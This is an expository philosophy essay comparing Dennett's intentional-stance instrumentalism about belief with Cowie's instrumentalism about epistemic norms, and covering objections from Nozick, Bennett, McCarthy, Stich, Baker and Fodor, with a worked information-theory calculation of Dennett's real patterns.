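# Instrumentalism about belief and about epistemic norms: what predictive usefulness can justify

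## Two theories called instrumentalism, and what usefulness might justify

Philosophers use the name instrumentalism for views that explain or justify something by its usefulness. Two such views concern belief, and their shared name makes them easy to confuse. Instrumentalists about belief hold that success in predicting behaviour is what justifies saying that a person, an animal or a machine believes something, whether or not the statement matches any state inside it. Instrumentalists about epistemic normativity hold that people have reason to believe what the evidence supports because doing so is useful in practice. Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) gave the first view its best-known form, and Christopher Cowie's *In defence of instrumentalism about epistemic normativity* (2014) defends the second.

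We ordinarily predict what people will do from what they believe and want. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* describes Jay, who wants to avoid Sally and has just heard that she will be at a party this evening. Anyone who knows both facts will expect Jay to stay away. This prediction uses one belief and one desire, and no information about Jay's brain.

Suppose he does stay at home. People make successful forecasts like this all the time, but it is harder to say what the success shows about Jay. Dennett describes two opposing pictures of belief. On the first, asking whether Jay has the belief is like asking whether he has a virus, because there is a fact inside him about which an observer makes a more or less educated guess. On the second, it is like asking whether he has style or talent, where the answer depends partly on the asker's interests. Dennett thinks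 it is a mistake to accept only one of these pictures.

### Belief, reasons and norms

In philosophy, a belief is an attitude toward a proposition, which is something that can be true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general form as a subject, an attitude and a proposition, as in "Ahmed hopes that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life." Somebody else might fear or believe the same thing. To believe a proposition is, roughly, to take it to be true, and to desire it is to want it to be true. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Belief* notes that in everyday English, as in Urdu and Swahili, "I believe that" often signals a strong, faith-like conviction. Philosophers don't require such conviction, so anyone who thinks there is milk in the fridge believes it.

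Beliefs also vary in strength. A degree of belief, or credence, is a number from 0 (certain that something is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). If Jay's credence that Sally will come to the party is 0.95, he will probably stay at home. If it is 0.1, he may go, even though he wants to avoid her just as much.

A belief ascription is a statement that some person, animal or system believes a proposition, such as "Jay believes that Sally will be at the party." Dennett more or less ascribes a belief when he says that a chess computer will not take your knight because it knows that it would then lose its rook.

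An epistemic reason is a consideration that counts for or against believing a claim because it bears on whether the claim is true. If the host tells Jay that Sally has accepted the invitation, that is an epistemic reason for him to believe she will come. Jay's wish for an excuse to stay in is not an epistemic reason, even if it causes the belief. *Epistemic Reasons I*, a survey of the subject, distinguishes the reasons for which people form attitudes, which may be bad, from considerations that actually count in favour of those attitudes. Evidence is the standard example of an epistemic reason, but philosophers dispute whether it is the only kind.

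An epistemic norm is a standard for believing well. Willoughby's *Embedded Epistemic Instrumentalism* lists some familiar ones: respecting your evidence, not believing contradictions, and not changing your beliefs arbitrarily. Côté-Bouchard's *Two Types of Epistemic Instrumentalism* points out that two questions about such norms often get mixed up: what the norms require, and why anyone should comply with them. The second question is about the norms' authority, or "normativity". A rule can apply to people without giving them a reason to follow it. For example, a law may apply to every adult even if some of them have no good reason to obey it.

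### Having a belief and having a reason to believe

Dennett's theory is about what it takes to have a belief. We can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it is rational and attributing to it the beliefs and desires it ought to have, a strategy Dennett calls the intentional stance. A believer is any system whose behaviour others can predict reliably and extensively in this way. On this theory, Jay is a believer because the stance nearly always predicts his behaviour, including on the night of the party, and the only way to confirm that he is one is to see how well it does so.

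"Instrumentalism" is an awkward label for this. Stich, in *Connectionism, Realism, and realism*, reports that Dennett adopted the word for his own account and later called the choice "a tactical error", since he had always been a realist of a sort. In the philosophy of science, an instrumentalist usually treats a theory as a calculating device whose statements need not be true. Dennett, by contrast, calls belief a perfectly objective phenomenon. Here the term means only that predictive success justifies ascribing a belief. Whether an ascription that predicts well is also true needs a separate argument.

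Cowie assumes that there are believers and asks why evidence gives them reasons to believe things. For example, if a reliable host tells Jay that Sally is coming, why does that give Jay a reason to believe it? *Constitutivism about Epistemic Normativity* (Cowie and Greenberg 2018) sets out three possible answers: the link between evidence and reasons is basic and has no explanation, it rests on the practical value of believing in line with the evidence, or it follows from the nature of belief. In the 2014 article, Cowie defends the practical answer, arguing that its rivals must treat it as a coincidence that following the evidence is both useful and something people have reason to do. This theory aims to explain why epistemic norms have authority, but, as Côté-Bouchard stresses, it leaves open exactly what they require.

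The two theories also differ in who benefits. In the first, the ascription is useful to the person making the forecast, while in the second, Jay's way of forming beliefs is useful to Jay. The first benefit can exist without the second. Suppose Jay's dread of Sally makes him believe she will be at every party, whatever anyone tells him. Friends who know this can predict him easily, but he misses many parties he would have enjoyed.

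### Neither theory implies the other

Côté-Bouchard describes Nancy, who has no desire to know Delaware's official beverage. A friend she knows to be extremely reliable tells her that it is milk. A philosopher who accepts Dennett's theory can say that Nancy now believes this, because ascribing the belief to her predicts how she will answer if somebody asks. The same philosopher can also say that Nancy has a reason to believe it that doesn't depend on any benefit, then or later, because evidence by itself gives people reasons. This second claim contradicts Cowie's theory but is compatible with Dennett's.

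Dennett can stay neutral here even though the intentional stance relies on the beliefs a system *ought* to have, because that "ought" is a guide to prediction. The predictor has to know what a rational agent in Nancy's position would believe, and can know this without a theory of why Nancy should be rational.

Instrumentalism about epistemic norms also doesn't depend on Dennett's instrumentalism about belief. *Epistemic instrumentalism and the reason to believe in accord with the evidence* (Sharadin 2016) quotes an example from the philosopher Hilary Kornblith, in which a shopper chooses between two toasters. To choose well, she has to work out what each purchase would lead to and how much she values the result. Inaccurate beliefs will spoil this calculation whatever she wants from a toaster. Kornblith concludes that people's interests, whatever they are, give them reason to believe in line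 with the evidence. This argument still works if, contrary to Dennett, beliefs are sentences stored in the brain in some inner code, and a thing without such sentences believes nothing, however predictable it is. Accurate stored sentences would help a shopper as much as accurate beliefs of any other kind.

A person can therefore hold any of four combinations.

| | Accepts Cowie's theory of reasons | Rejects it |
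|---|---|---|
| **Accepts Dennett's theory of belief** | Jay is a believer because he is predictable as a rational agent, and he has reason to follow the evidence because doing so is useful. | Jay is a believer because he is predictable as a rational agent, and his reason to follow the evidence has some other source. |
| **Rejects it** | Something other than predictability makes Jay a believer, and he has reason to follow the evidence because doing so is useful. | Something other than predictability makes Jay a believer, and his reason to follow the evidence has some other source. |

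All four are consistent, though they need not be equally plausible. Rejecting a theory also leaves open what should replace it, and some authors are hard to place. Papineau (1999), for example, derives the norms of judgement from moral and personal values that people attach to truth. Sharadin lists him among the instrumentalists about epistemic normativity, while Côté-Bouchard reads him as an instrumentalist about what the norms require but not about why they bind.

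Support for one theory does not carry over to the other. A thousand correct predictions about Jay would not explain why he should trust his host, and a proof that following the evidence is always useful would not show whether a chess computer has beliefs.

### Two misreadings

Cowie's 2014 article is about the normativity of evidence. He does not defend the view that beliefs and desires are useful posits, although a reader from the philosophy of mind may think he does. In the later chapter, which does discuss the nature of belief, Cowie and Greenberg argue that there is insufficient reason to accept that the concept of belief already contains a norm of truth. That conclusion fits equally well with the view that beliefs are inner states and the view that they are patterns in behaviour.

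The other misreading casts the philosopher Sharon Street as a defender of objective standards for belief against the instrumentalists, when her position is closer to the reverse. Street (2009), in *Evolution and the Normativity of Epistemic Reasons*, asks whether facts count as reasons for belief because of our own evaluative attitudes or independently of them. Her example is the fact that all tigers encountered so far were carnivorous, which people treat as a reason to believe that the next one will be too. According to *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a set of critical teaching notes on the article, she answers that reasons for belief depend on attitudes. Her opponents are the realists who deny this, and *Street on evolution and the normativity of epistemic reasons* (2015) defends them against her. Sharadin even counts her as an instrumentalist.

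Street's account of what belief is makes trouble for anyone who thinks that prediction is all there is to belief. On that account, a creature believes a proposition only if it takes whatever it regards as bearing on the proposition's truth to be a reason for or against believing it. It seems that a system could be thoroughly predictable without taking anything as a reason. A follower of Dennett may reply that taking something as a reason is just another pattern in behaviour, and it is not obvious who is right.

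### Four claims that usefulness might support

Someone could cite the success of the forecast about Jay to support at least four claims. The division is this report's own, and neither Dennett nor Cowie uses it.

1. Talk of what Jay believes is worth using.
2. It is true that Jay believes Sally will be at the party.
3. The belief is a state inside Jay that carries this content and helps to cause his staying at home.
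4. Jay is subject to epistemic norms, so that he ought to give the belief up if the host rings to say that Sally is ill.

A record of good forecasts largely establishes the first, provided there is some check that an easier method would not have done as well. Even the second requires an argument. Dennett recalls an electrician who explained how to protect a water pump by saying that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground, but sometimes gets tricked into taking second-best paths. The advice was useful because it implied that a better path would draw the lightning away from the pump, but hardly anyone would conclude that lightning has desires. Dennett thinks it is hopeless to look for a line between real believers and things that are merely convenient to treat as believers. He emphasizes how much of a system's behaviour we can predict by treating it as a believer, and how reliably.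 The first serious dispute is whether such predictive success is enough to show that attributions of belief are true as well as useful.

Dennett is careful about the step from the second claim to the third. He distinguishes the pattern in people's behaviour that talk of belief and desire describes from a roughly matching pattern in the brain that might produce it. He regards the pattern in behaviour as established beyond reasonable doubt. He expects some loose version of the hypothesis about the brain to prove correct, but insists that this is far from assured and that someone can doubt it without doubting the pattern in behaviour. If he is right, it can be true that Jay believes Sally is coming even if no matching state is found in his head.

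The fourth claim is about what Jay ought to do, while the other three are about what he does and what he is like. People find fault with Jay if he still expects Sally after the host has rung, but nobody blames lightning for taking a second-best path. Some philosophers hold that being subject to a norm of truth is part of what makes a state a belief. If they are right, the fourth claim follows from the second, and a system that isn't subject to the norms is not a believer. If they are wrong, a system might be a believer in every respect and its reasons for following the evidence would still need a separate source, which a theory like Cowie's is meant to supply.

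Accepting a later claim on the list therefore does not always require accepting the earlier ones, since a person can accept the fourth and suspend judgement on the third. The argument is about which of the claims usefulness can justify. Those who regard talk of belief as a useful fiction think it justifies only the first. Dennett thinks that enough predictive success also justifies the second, and he leaves the third to research on the brain.

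## Dennett: a believer is whatever the intentional stance predicts

Dennett's theory is that being predictable as a rational agent makes something a believer. It is a form of interpretationism, which some philosophers now apply to language models. Dennett defended his theory from *Intentional Systems* (1971) onward, and admitted ten years later that his arguments had persuaded few people and drawn many supposed counterexamples. His case depends on showing that the predictions succeed because behaviour contains a pattern that exists whether or not anyone looks for it.

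### Three ways to predict a thing

In *True Believers*, Dennett compares three methods of prediction. Someone who takes the physical stance predicts a thing's behaviour from its physical make-up, the forces acting on it and the laws of physics. A physicist does this with an exotic material, and so does a cook who knows what happens to a pot left too long on the burner. In principle the method works for everything, but nobody could carry out the calculation for something as complicated as a person.

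A predictor who takes the design stance ignores most of the physical detail and assumes that the thing has a certain design and will behave accordingly. Almost anyone can glance at an alarm clock and tell when it will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. Hearts and kidneys are predictable in the same way. The method fails when the thing breaks or conditions are too strange. To predict what a clock will do when full of liquid helium, you have to go back to physics.

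Taking the intentional stance means also assuming that the thing is rational. Someone playing against a chess computer usually knows nothing about its circuits or program, but can still work out a good move and expect the computer to make it. Each step from the physical to the design to the intentional stance makes prediction easier but riskier. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) accepts that physical predictions override design predictions, which override intentional ones, but notes that the extra accuracy usually requires an unmanageable amount of calculation.

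Vermaas and co-authors dispute this ordering. They argue that people describe artefacts from two different design stances, and that once these are separated, design no longer fits neatly between the physical and intentional stances. Dennett's account of belief can survive this correction, since it requires only that we can predict some things well by taking the intentional stance.

### The strategy step by step

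Suppose someone wants to predict whether Jay will go to the party. The strategy has four steps:

1. Treat Jay as a rational agent.
2. Work out what he ought to believe, given his place in the world and his purposes.
3. Work out what he ought to want, on the same basis.
4. Work out what an agent with those beliefs and desires ought to do, and predict that he will do it.

Dennett's rule for the second step is to attribute to the system all the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience so far has made available. A person sitting in a room could easily find out the ratio of spectacle-wearers to trouser-wearers, but normally doesn't, because nobody cares. But when a fact is important and in plain view, we are very reluctant to accept that someone doesn't know it. If a man watched somebody load a gun, hardly anyone will believe him when he says he didn't know it was loaded.

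The rule attributes slightly too much, because people forget things, and it leaves out false beliefs. Dennett thinks a false belief needs a special history, made up mostly of true beliefs. A man who wrongly believes there is a snake on the barstool also believes, correctly, that he is in a bar, that the stool is about a yard away and that he seems to see a snake on it. Dennett guesses the rule covers at least nine tenths of anyone's beliefs, though he doubts that beliefs can really be counted.

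The predictor attributes desires in a similar way. It starts with basic ones, such as survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and adds a desire for whatever the system believes is the best means to them. Odd or self-destructive desires need a special explanation, just as false beliefs do. The predictor also starts by assuming that the system reasons perfectly, believing everything that follows from its beliefs and never contradicting itself, and then lowers this standard as circumstances require. In practice, the system only has to be rational enough to draw the conclusions that matter to its present situation.

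The strategy often fails to single out one action. In a typical chess position, perhaps only half a dozen of the many legal moves have any merit, so a predictor who expects a sensible move can exclude most of the possibilities. Dennett also imagines the US secretary of state announcing that he is a paid agent of the KGB. Although nothing like this has happened before, anyone can predict that the president will meet the cabinet, that the secretary will lose his duties during an investigation, and that newspapers will print editorials about it. No one could make those predictions using any workable extension of physics or biology.

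### The norm inside the prediction

The word "ought" is essential to this procedure. The predictor cannot work out what Jay believes just from the light that reached his eyes and the sounds that reached his ears. The predictor also needs a standard for what someone should conclude from such evidence and, to predict what Jay will do, a standard for what someone should do given certain beliefs and aims. A forecast from the intentional stance therefore combines a judgement about what would be rational with a bet that the system will comply.

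When a prediction fails, the predictor usually keeps assuming that the person is rational and revises the beliefs ascribed to him. If Jay turns up at the party after all, his friends will first suppose that he never heard Sally was coming, or that he minds her less than they thought. They will stop treating him as rational only after many such failures. Prediction of this kind always depends on standards of rationality, because those standards help determine which beliefs the predictor ascribes. A predictor who had no idea what counts as good reasoning could not use the method. This does not settle whether Jay himself is answerable to those standards.

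### The Martian and the Earthling

The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested an objection involving Martians so intelligent that people are to them what simple thermostats are to engineers. They can predict everything we do from the movements of particles, so they don't need to think of us as wanting or believing anything. From their point of view, it seems we would not be believers. If so, whether someone is a believer depends on how intelligent the observer is.

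Dennett replies that these Martians would miss what an event has in common with countless others that would have had the same result. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and predict the exact motions of his fingers on the phone and the vibrations of his vocal cords. They could do this without knowing that the market would have carried on in just the same way if he had used different finger movements or different words, or if another broker had placed the order.

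He then imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and an Earthling, who both watch Mrs Gardner answer her telephone. She says hello to someone she calls "dear", asks whether he is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and tells him to pick up some wine and drive carefully. The Earthling predicts that within an hour a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating an enormous number of interactions, including the slowing of the car at an intersection five miles away, which prevents a collision. He can't understand how the Earthling made her prediction, or how she could know that the man who got out to buy the wine would get back in.

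The Earthling knew because the outcome did not depend on most of what the Martian calculated. If traffic had blocked one road, the husband would have taken another, and he could have bought the wine from any of several shops. When we describe his beliefs and desires, we pick out what would have stayed the same through all these changes.

Dennett points out a flaw in his own story. A Martian who bets against the Earthling is already treating her as someone with beliefs and a wish to win, so it is odd that he can't see other humans the same way. Dennett suggests that disguising her as a Martian might fix the story, but he also concludes from the flaw that beings that theorize and communicate cannot avoid taking the intentional stance toward themselves and each other.

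The story gives good reason to think that the Martian misses a real pattern, but weaker reason to think that this pattern is all there is to belief. Someone could accept the pattern and still think that having beliefs takes something more, such as the right sort of brain state. Dennett adds no such condition, partly because he sees no principled place to draw the line, and critics have pressed him hardest on this point.

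### Why he resists the label "instrumentalist"

Dennett thinks the success of the intentional stance is a fact about the world, so he does not regard belief-talk as a mere calculating device. People can choose whether to adopt the stance, but its success doesn't depend on their choice. He contrasts it with astrology, another elaborate system for predicting people, and remarks that people have got rich by selling astrology's patterns but never by betting on them.

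Dennett compares beliefs with centres of gravity. An object's centre of gravity is a mathematical point with no colour or mass, and no one could find it by cutting the object open. Yet it has a definite location, and people who ignore it when loading a boat may capsize. Peter Smith objected to the comparison because centres of gravity are useful fictions, whereas Dennett insists that belief-talk describes something genuine. Fred Dretske criticised it from the other direction, saying that he was a realist about centres of gravity.

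Dennett responds by separating the question of whether abstract objects exist from the question of whether they earn a place in our descriptions of the world. On the first question, a centre of gravity is no better off than "Dennett's lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he has ever lost. But unlike the lost sock centre, a centre of gravity earns a place in our descriptions because it helps to represent real forces. Dennett wants to say that beliefs are real in this second way. He calls the position mild realism, and when he asks whether it is a sort of instrumentalism or a sort of realism, he answers that the view is clearer than either label.

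### What makes a pattern real

People sometimes see patterns that aren't there, such as faces in clouds, so Dennett needs a definition of a real pattern. He takes his from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's account of randomness. A series is random if nothing shorter than a complete copy of it will reproduce it exactly. So data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than a list of every item, even if nobody ever finds that description.

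Dennett illustrates this with six pictures, A to F. Each has 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. The same program printed them all, alternating ten black dots with ten white ones in each row to make five black bars. It also added random errors, or "noise", in varying amounts. Picture D is almost perfect. Pictures A and C have 25% noise, and the bars are still visible. Picture F has so much noise that the dots look random, and Dennett says readers must take his word for how he made it.

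A complete list of the dots takes 900 bits, one for each dot. The alternative is to state the rule for the bars and then list the dots that depart from it. Dennett does not calculate how long this second description would be, but a standard formula from information theory supplies the answer. If each dot departs from the rule independently with probability *p*, the best possible code for the departures needs on average

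*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

bits per dot. At 10% noise this is about 0.469, and multiplying by 900 gives 422 bits.

| Noise | Expected departures | Bits needed to list them | Saving on 900 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 73 | 827 |
| 10% | 90 | 422 | 478 |
| 25% | 225 | 730 | 170 |
| 50% | 450 | 900 | 0 |

The rule for the bars also takes some bits, so at 50% noise the second description is slightly longer than the complete list. On Dennett's definition, the bars are no longer there, even though the program that produced them is the same. At 25% noise, the rule is wrong about a quarter of the dots but still describes a real pattern.

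The definition requires only that a shorter description exist. An obvious way to list departures is to give each dot's number, which takes 10 bits. Listing 90 departures this way takes 900 bits, so someone who used this code would conclude that a picture with 10% noise has no pattern. They would be wrong, because a better code gives a shorter description.

Dennett argues that an observer can't cheat by choosing a convenient code, such as calling the pictures "A", "B" and so on, because a code has to be able to describe any 900-dot picture, and names for all of them would on average be as long as the complete list of dots. For any code fixed in advance, fewer than two in a million of all possible pictures can be shortened by 20 bits or more, so an observer who saves 170 bits is not imagining the pattern.

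Dennett uses betting to connect this to prediction. If the next dots continue the pattern, someone who bets on the bars and allows for the right number of errors will make money. Another observer may find some order in what the first treats as noise, and so make fewer errors but need much harder calculations. Both can get rich, and Dennett thinks both patterns are real.

Dennett uses John Conway's Game of Life to get from dots to beliefs. The game is a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every tick, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three goes on, and all others go off. Some shapes move across the grid, and in principle a large enough collection of them can work as a computer, though one design would take about ten trillion cells. Suppose such a computer is playing chess. You could predict what the grid will do next by applying the rule to trillions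 of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks, or you could work out White's best move in your head. The second method will sometimes be wrong, because the program may play badly, but it takes vastly less calculation. Dennett thinks we avoid just as much calculation when we predict that a person will duck if someone throws a brick at him.

If predictive success makes belief ascriptions true, more than one account of a person can sometimes be equally good. Dennett describes two people, Brown and Jones, who interpret Ella's behaviour in slightly different ways, and each predicts it very well over the long run. When they disagree, perhaps about something momentous, sometimes Brown is right and sometimes Jones is, with no pattern in their errors that would help either to improve. Dennett concludes that nothing deeper need settle which of them has described her real beliefs. Donald Davidson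 had compared such alternatives to Fahrenheit and Celsius, two scales for one temperature, but Dennett thinks the disagreement can be more serious because Brown and Jones make different predictions.

### Thermostats

The best-known objection is that the theory counts far too many things as believers. We might say that a thermostat turns off the boiler when it believes the room is warm enough. If being predictable in this way makes something a believer, a thermostat seems to be one, and many people take this as proof that the theory is wrong.

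Dennett does not count everything we can predict from the intentional stance as a believer. We can predict a lectern perfectly by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants to stay there, but we already knew that it would stay put, so these attitudes add no predictive power. The thermostat is a harder case. Dennett mostly accepts that it has beliefs and tries to make this conclusion less shocking. A thermostat has no concept of heat. The same device, connected to other equipment, could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so at most it believes that something or other is too much one way or the other.

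Dennett imagines giving the thermostat eyes that can recognize shivering people, ears to hear complaints, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the job of buying its own fuel. Each addition leaves fewer other places where it would work, and gives us more reason to say that its states are about heat and about the room it is in. Dennett thinks there is no point at which real belief begins, and that people differ from thermostats in degree, though enormously.

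Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, argues that this concedes too much. He asks what entitles us to explain an animal's movements by its beliefs when chemistry offers a deeper and more precise explanation. Ignorance of the chemistry is a weak answer, because a better chemist would then lose the entitlement. Bennett answers that belief explanations can group behaviour that chemical explanations would not. An animal may stalk, dig, climb or wait, in response to quite different sights and smells, and these episodes may have nothing in common except that each is a way of getting food. Under what he calls the unity condition, we may ascribe beliefs and desires only where they unify otherwise disparate episodes.

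He contrasts this with a sea creature that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. One kind of stimulus always triggers one kind of movement, which accounts for all the behaviour and leaves nothing for a belief about food to explain. The condition has to allow for error, so Bennett also counts situations that only seem to the animal like ones in which it could get food. The condition also helps to determine what an animal believes or wants. If a monkey's alarm cries only made its companions climb trees, we would have no reason to say more than that it wants them in the trees. If the cries occur whenever the companions could use the information that a leopard is near, in whatever way, we have some reason to say that the monkey wants them to believe this.

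A thermostat fails the test, because we lose nothing by replacing talk of its beliefs with "it closes the switch when the temperature falls below 65 degrees." Bennett accepts that unity comes in degrees, but insists that some things can have too little of it to qualify at all.

John McCarthy, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, thought Dennett had erred the other way. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he held that ascribing beliefs to a machine is sometimes correct, if done conservatively, and sometimes necessary to express what we know about its state. In *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), he suggests that Dennett demands overly complete sets of beliefs and goals in order to convince sceptics. McCarthy compares this to starting the number system at 2 so that numbers will seem worth having. On this scale, a thermostat is at level 1, or perhaps 2. He adds that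 ordinary people can often most easily express what they know about their thermostat in terms of belief, even though repairmen think about its design and physics.

McCarthy is probably right that such talk is convenient, but Dennett himself rejects justifications based on convenience for people who don't know how the device works. He says it would be intolerable if something were a believer for one observer and not for a cleverer one. Bennett's condition avoids this, because whether a simpler description covers the same behaviour does not depend on who knows it. It also fills a gap in the definition of a real pattern. That definition requires only that belief-talk be shorter than a full physical record. Belief-talk about a thermostat may well meet that requirement, but it is no shorter than the sentence about the switch. Dennett would do better to require that belief-talk also be shorter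 than the best simple rival description. People would easily meet this requirement, since no short list of stimuli and movements covers all the ways of ordering 500 shares. Because the added requirement concerns only behaviour, it does not settle what to say about a machine that behaves intelligently by looking up every answer in a stored table.

### Irrational believers

People are also less rational than the strategy assumes. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, gives the example of an astronaut who sends his craft into a spin. He may have miscalculated the setting by hand, or he may have seen a nearby asteroid but forgotten to allow for its gravity. Both explanations are ordinary, and in both he fails to draw the right conclusion from his beliefs, which an ideally rational agent would never do. Desires raise the same problem, since a man with a severe allergy to chocolate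 may still want the bar at the checkout and eat it.

Stich finds two replies in Dennett's writings. The stricter one, which he calls the hard line, is that we can't describe people in terms of beliefs when they are irrational, and have to use the design or physical stance instead. Stich thinks this is plainly false. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives him two cents too little in change, Stich assumes that the boy isn't yet very good at sums, not that he thinks quarters are worth 23 cents or is trying to cheat. On the hard line, psychologists who study common errors of reasoning would be talking nonsense, because their hypotheses describe people who believe some things and fail to infer others.

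Stich denies that evolution supports the hard line. Dennett says that natural selection has designed us to believe what we ought to believe, which would make irrationality rare. Stich answers that selection favours useful beliefs, and false ones are sometimes more useful. An animal that falls ill after one meal may be better off treating all similar foods as poisonous, even if most are harmless. An invalid method can also give the right answer most of the time.

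The other reply, the soft line, starts with ideal rationality and adjusts it to fit the limits of a particular person or species. Dennett was not always happy with this. In one passage that Stich quotes, he compares it to a rule allowing a certain number of illegal moves in chess. In a later one, he accepts that we learn a good deal about human weaknesses from experience, but insists that we add this knowledge to a framework that is still normative.

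The soft line is much more plausible, and the 1991 account of patterns makes it easier to defend. Many mistakes are regular, so a description that includes them will predict better than one that treats them as noise and allows for a certain number, just as an observer of the dots may find some order within the noise. One such description is "He wants to give the right change and is bad at subtraction." Dennett can say that it is true because it predicts well, and still say that it starts from a standard, since nobody could identify the boy's mistake without knowing the right answer.

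Stich thinks that the standard we start from is ourselves. When we say that someone believes something, we mean that they are in a state similar to the one that would lead us to say it sincerely. This explains why we find familiar mistakes easy to understand and bizarre ones hard. Stich imagines Otto, who has memorized the instruction to evacuate the building if the red light flashes. Otto sees the light flash but claims that it never occurred to him to give the order. We look for a hidden motive because we can't imagine making that mistake. We can easily accept, however, that an engineer overlooked a consequence that no mathematician had yet proved.

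If Stich is right, we can predict people without a theory of what they ought to believe. He doubts that there could be such a theory, because it would have to settle whether Descartes ought to have believed his theory of vortices, and whether a frog ought to believe that there is an insect to its right or only some food. The two accounts seem to differ on creatures that reason better than we do. Dennett's method should work very well on them, while Stich's account implies that the less their inferences resemble ours, the harder it should be for us to say what they believe. Strong chess computers are evidence for Dennett's account, at least within chess, because we predict their moves better by asking what the best move is than by asking what we would play. Stich's account is more natural for Otto and the boy at the lemonade stand. So Dennett's strategy requires a norm, but it may not be the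 only strategy that people use.

### Baker's charge of inconsistency

Lynne Rudder Baker's *Instrumental Intentionality* (1988) makes a more general objection. Many philosophers who think everything is physical see only two options: either beliefs and desires are scientifically respectable, or every statement that ascribes them is false. Dennett seems to offer a third, that these statements are legitimate because they are useful instruments. Baker argues that he cannot reconcile this with his physicalism, because his official theory conflicts with how he actually treats its key concepts. She concludes that instrumentalism about beliefs is not a genuine third option.

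Dennett's statements about belief point in different directions. Stich quotes him describing beliefs in one place as "idealized fictions" for predicting and explaining action, and in another as something between abstractions and concrete things. On Dennett's official theory, anything predictable enough is a believer, whatever its origin. Yet Bennett notes that Dennett also claims, in his 1987 book *The Intentional Stance*, that we can identify an animal's beliefs only by reference to what natural selection designed it to do. Bennett objects that people ascribed beliefs for centuries before anyone had thought of evolution.

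Some of this is just a change of mind, and Baker allows that Dennett may no longer hold all the views she criticizes. By 1991 he had replaced talk of fictions with mild realism. He also denies that beliefs as he understands them are abstractions with no effects. A "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, because more passers-by in New York will come to believe that lunch is free. The sign's meaning predicts the crowd far better than its colour or lettering does, and Dennett thinks that finding a predictive pattern like this amounts to finding a cause. Bennett suggests repairing the view by defending statements such as "Ella believes that it will rain" without assuming that there are also things called beliefs. Dennett could also drop the claim about evolution, since nothing in the four steps of the strategy requires it.

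One conflict is harder to remove. In a reply that Stich quotes, Dennett grants that it would upset our convictions about believers if some "people" turned out to be organic puppets under the remote control of Martians. Stich asks why it should, since the puppets would be as predictable as anyone else and so count as believers under the official theory. Dennett could answer that the beliefs belong to the Martians, and that the best interpretation covers both the controllers and the bodies they control. But we could not learn this from the puppets' behaviour alone. We would have to find the transmitters, and then facts about what produces behaviour would help us decide who has the beliefs.

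## Rival accounts: inner causes, surface dispositions and useful fictions

Predictable behaviour may not be enough for belief if finding a radio transmitter could change our minds about whether a body has beliefs. Inner-cause realists hold that beliefs are inner states that carry content and cause behaviour. On their view, Jay's belief that Sally will be at the party lets us predict that he will stay at home because the belief helps to keep him there. Superficialists think that beliefs exist but consist in surface patterns of action, thought and feeling. Mental fictionalists regard belief-talk as a useful fiction. All three groups accept that the predictions work but disagree about why.

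### Fodor's argument from success

Jerry Fodor defended inner-cause realism in *Psychosemantics* (1987). As Jones, Mulaire and Stich explain in *Staving Off Catastrophe* (1991), a review of the book, he thinks a psychological theory endorses beliefs and desires only if it postulates states that meet three conditions. The states must have content we can evaluate, for example as true or false; they must have causal powers; and most of what common sense assumes about how beliefs and desires work must be true of them.

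The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)* describes Fodor as an early proponent of the claim that a mental state's role in a cognitive system makes it the state it is, whatever the system is made of. Computers gave him a model of how mental states could cause one another in ways that fit their content. A computer responds only to the shapes of its symbols, but a programmer can choose rules that also fit the symbols' meanings. Suppose Jay's brain stores one sentence meaning "If Sally is at the party, I'll stay at home" and another meaning "Sally will be at the party." A process that responds only to the shapes of these sentences could produce a third, meaning "I'll stay at home", which then causes him to stay. Anyone who knew what the first two sentences meant could predict the result.

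Fodor's case for such states rests on how well belief-talk works. We can set it out as an argument:

1. People predict one another widely and reliably by ascribing beliefs and desires.
2. The best explanation of this success is that people have inner states with roughly the contents we ascribe, and that these states cause behaviour in roughly the way common sense assumes.
3. We have good reason to accept the best explanation of a success like this.
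4. So we have good reason to think that people have such inner states.

Doctors reason the same way when they conclude from the course of an illness that a patient has a virus. Fodor adds that we have no other vocabulary for stating general truths about what people do and would do.

Jones and colleagues point out that no science is likely to mention comfortable chairs or rewarding friendships, yet nobody doubts that these exist. It may therefore seem odd to make belief depend on what science finds inside people. They think Fodor would answer that beliefs matter because we use them in causal explanations, which are false if no science recognizes such states. We could still keep the word "belief", just as we call people phlegmatic although we no longer think that an excess of phlegm makes them so. But Jones and colleagues agree with Fodor that beliefs which explained no behaviour would hardly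 be worth arguing over.

The second premise is the weak point. Dennett can agree that something in Jay's brain produces his predictable behaviour while doubting that it divides into separate states, one for each belief. In *Defending Minimal Non-Realism*, Posłajko endorses Amir Horowitz's principle that a theory's success supports only the parts of it that contribute to its predictions and explanations. The forecast about Jay used the content of one belief and one desire, but no assumption about how his brain stores them. By this principle, the forecast gives much more support to the claim that he has the belief than to the claim that the belief is an inner cause.

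A thought experiment by Hilary Putnam raises a further difficulty. A distant planet has an exact copy of each of us, but its rivers contain XYZ, a compound that looks like H₂O. When Jay says "Water is wet", he expresses a belief about H₂O, while his copy uses the same words to express a belief about XYZ. Their beliefs differ although their brains are alike. Fodor accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that common sense implies this. He also thinks that a science of the mind should classify states by their causal powers, and that Jay and his copy have states with the same powers. So the science can't use contents as we ordinarily ascribe them.

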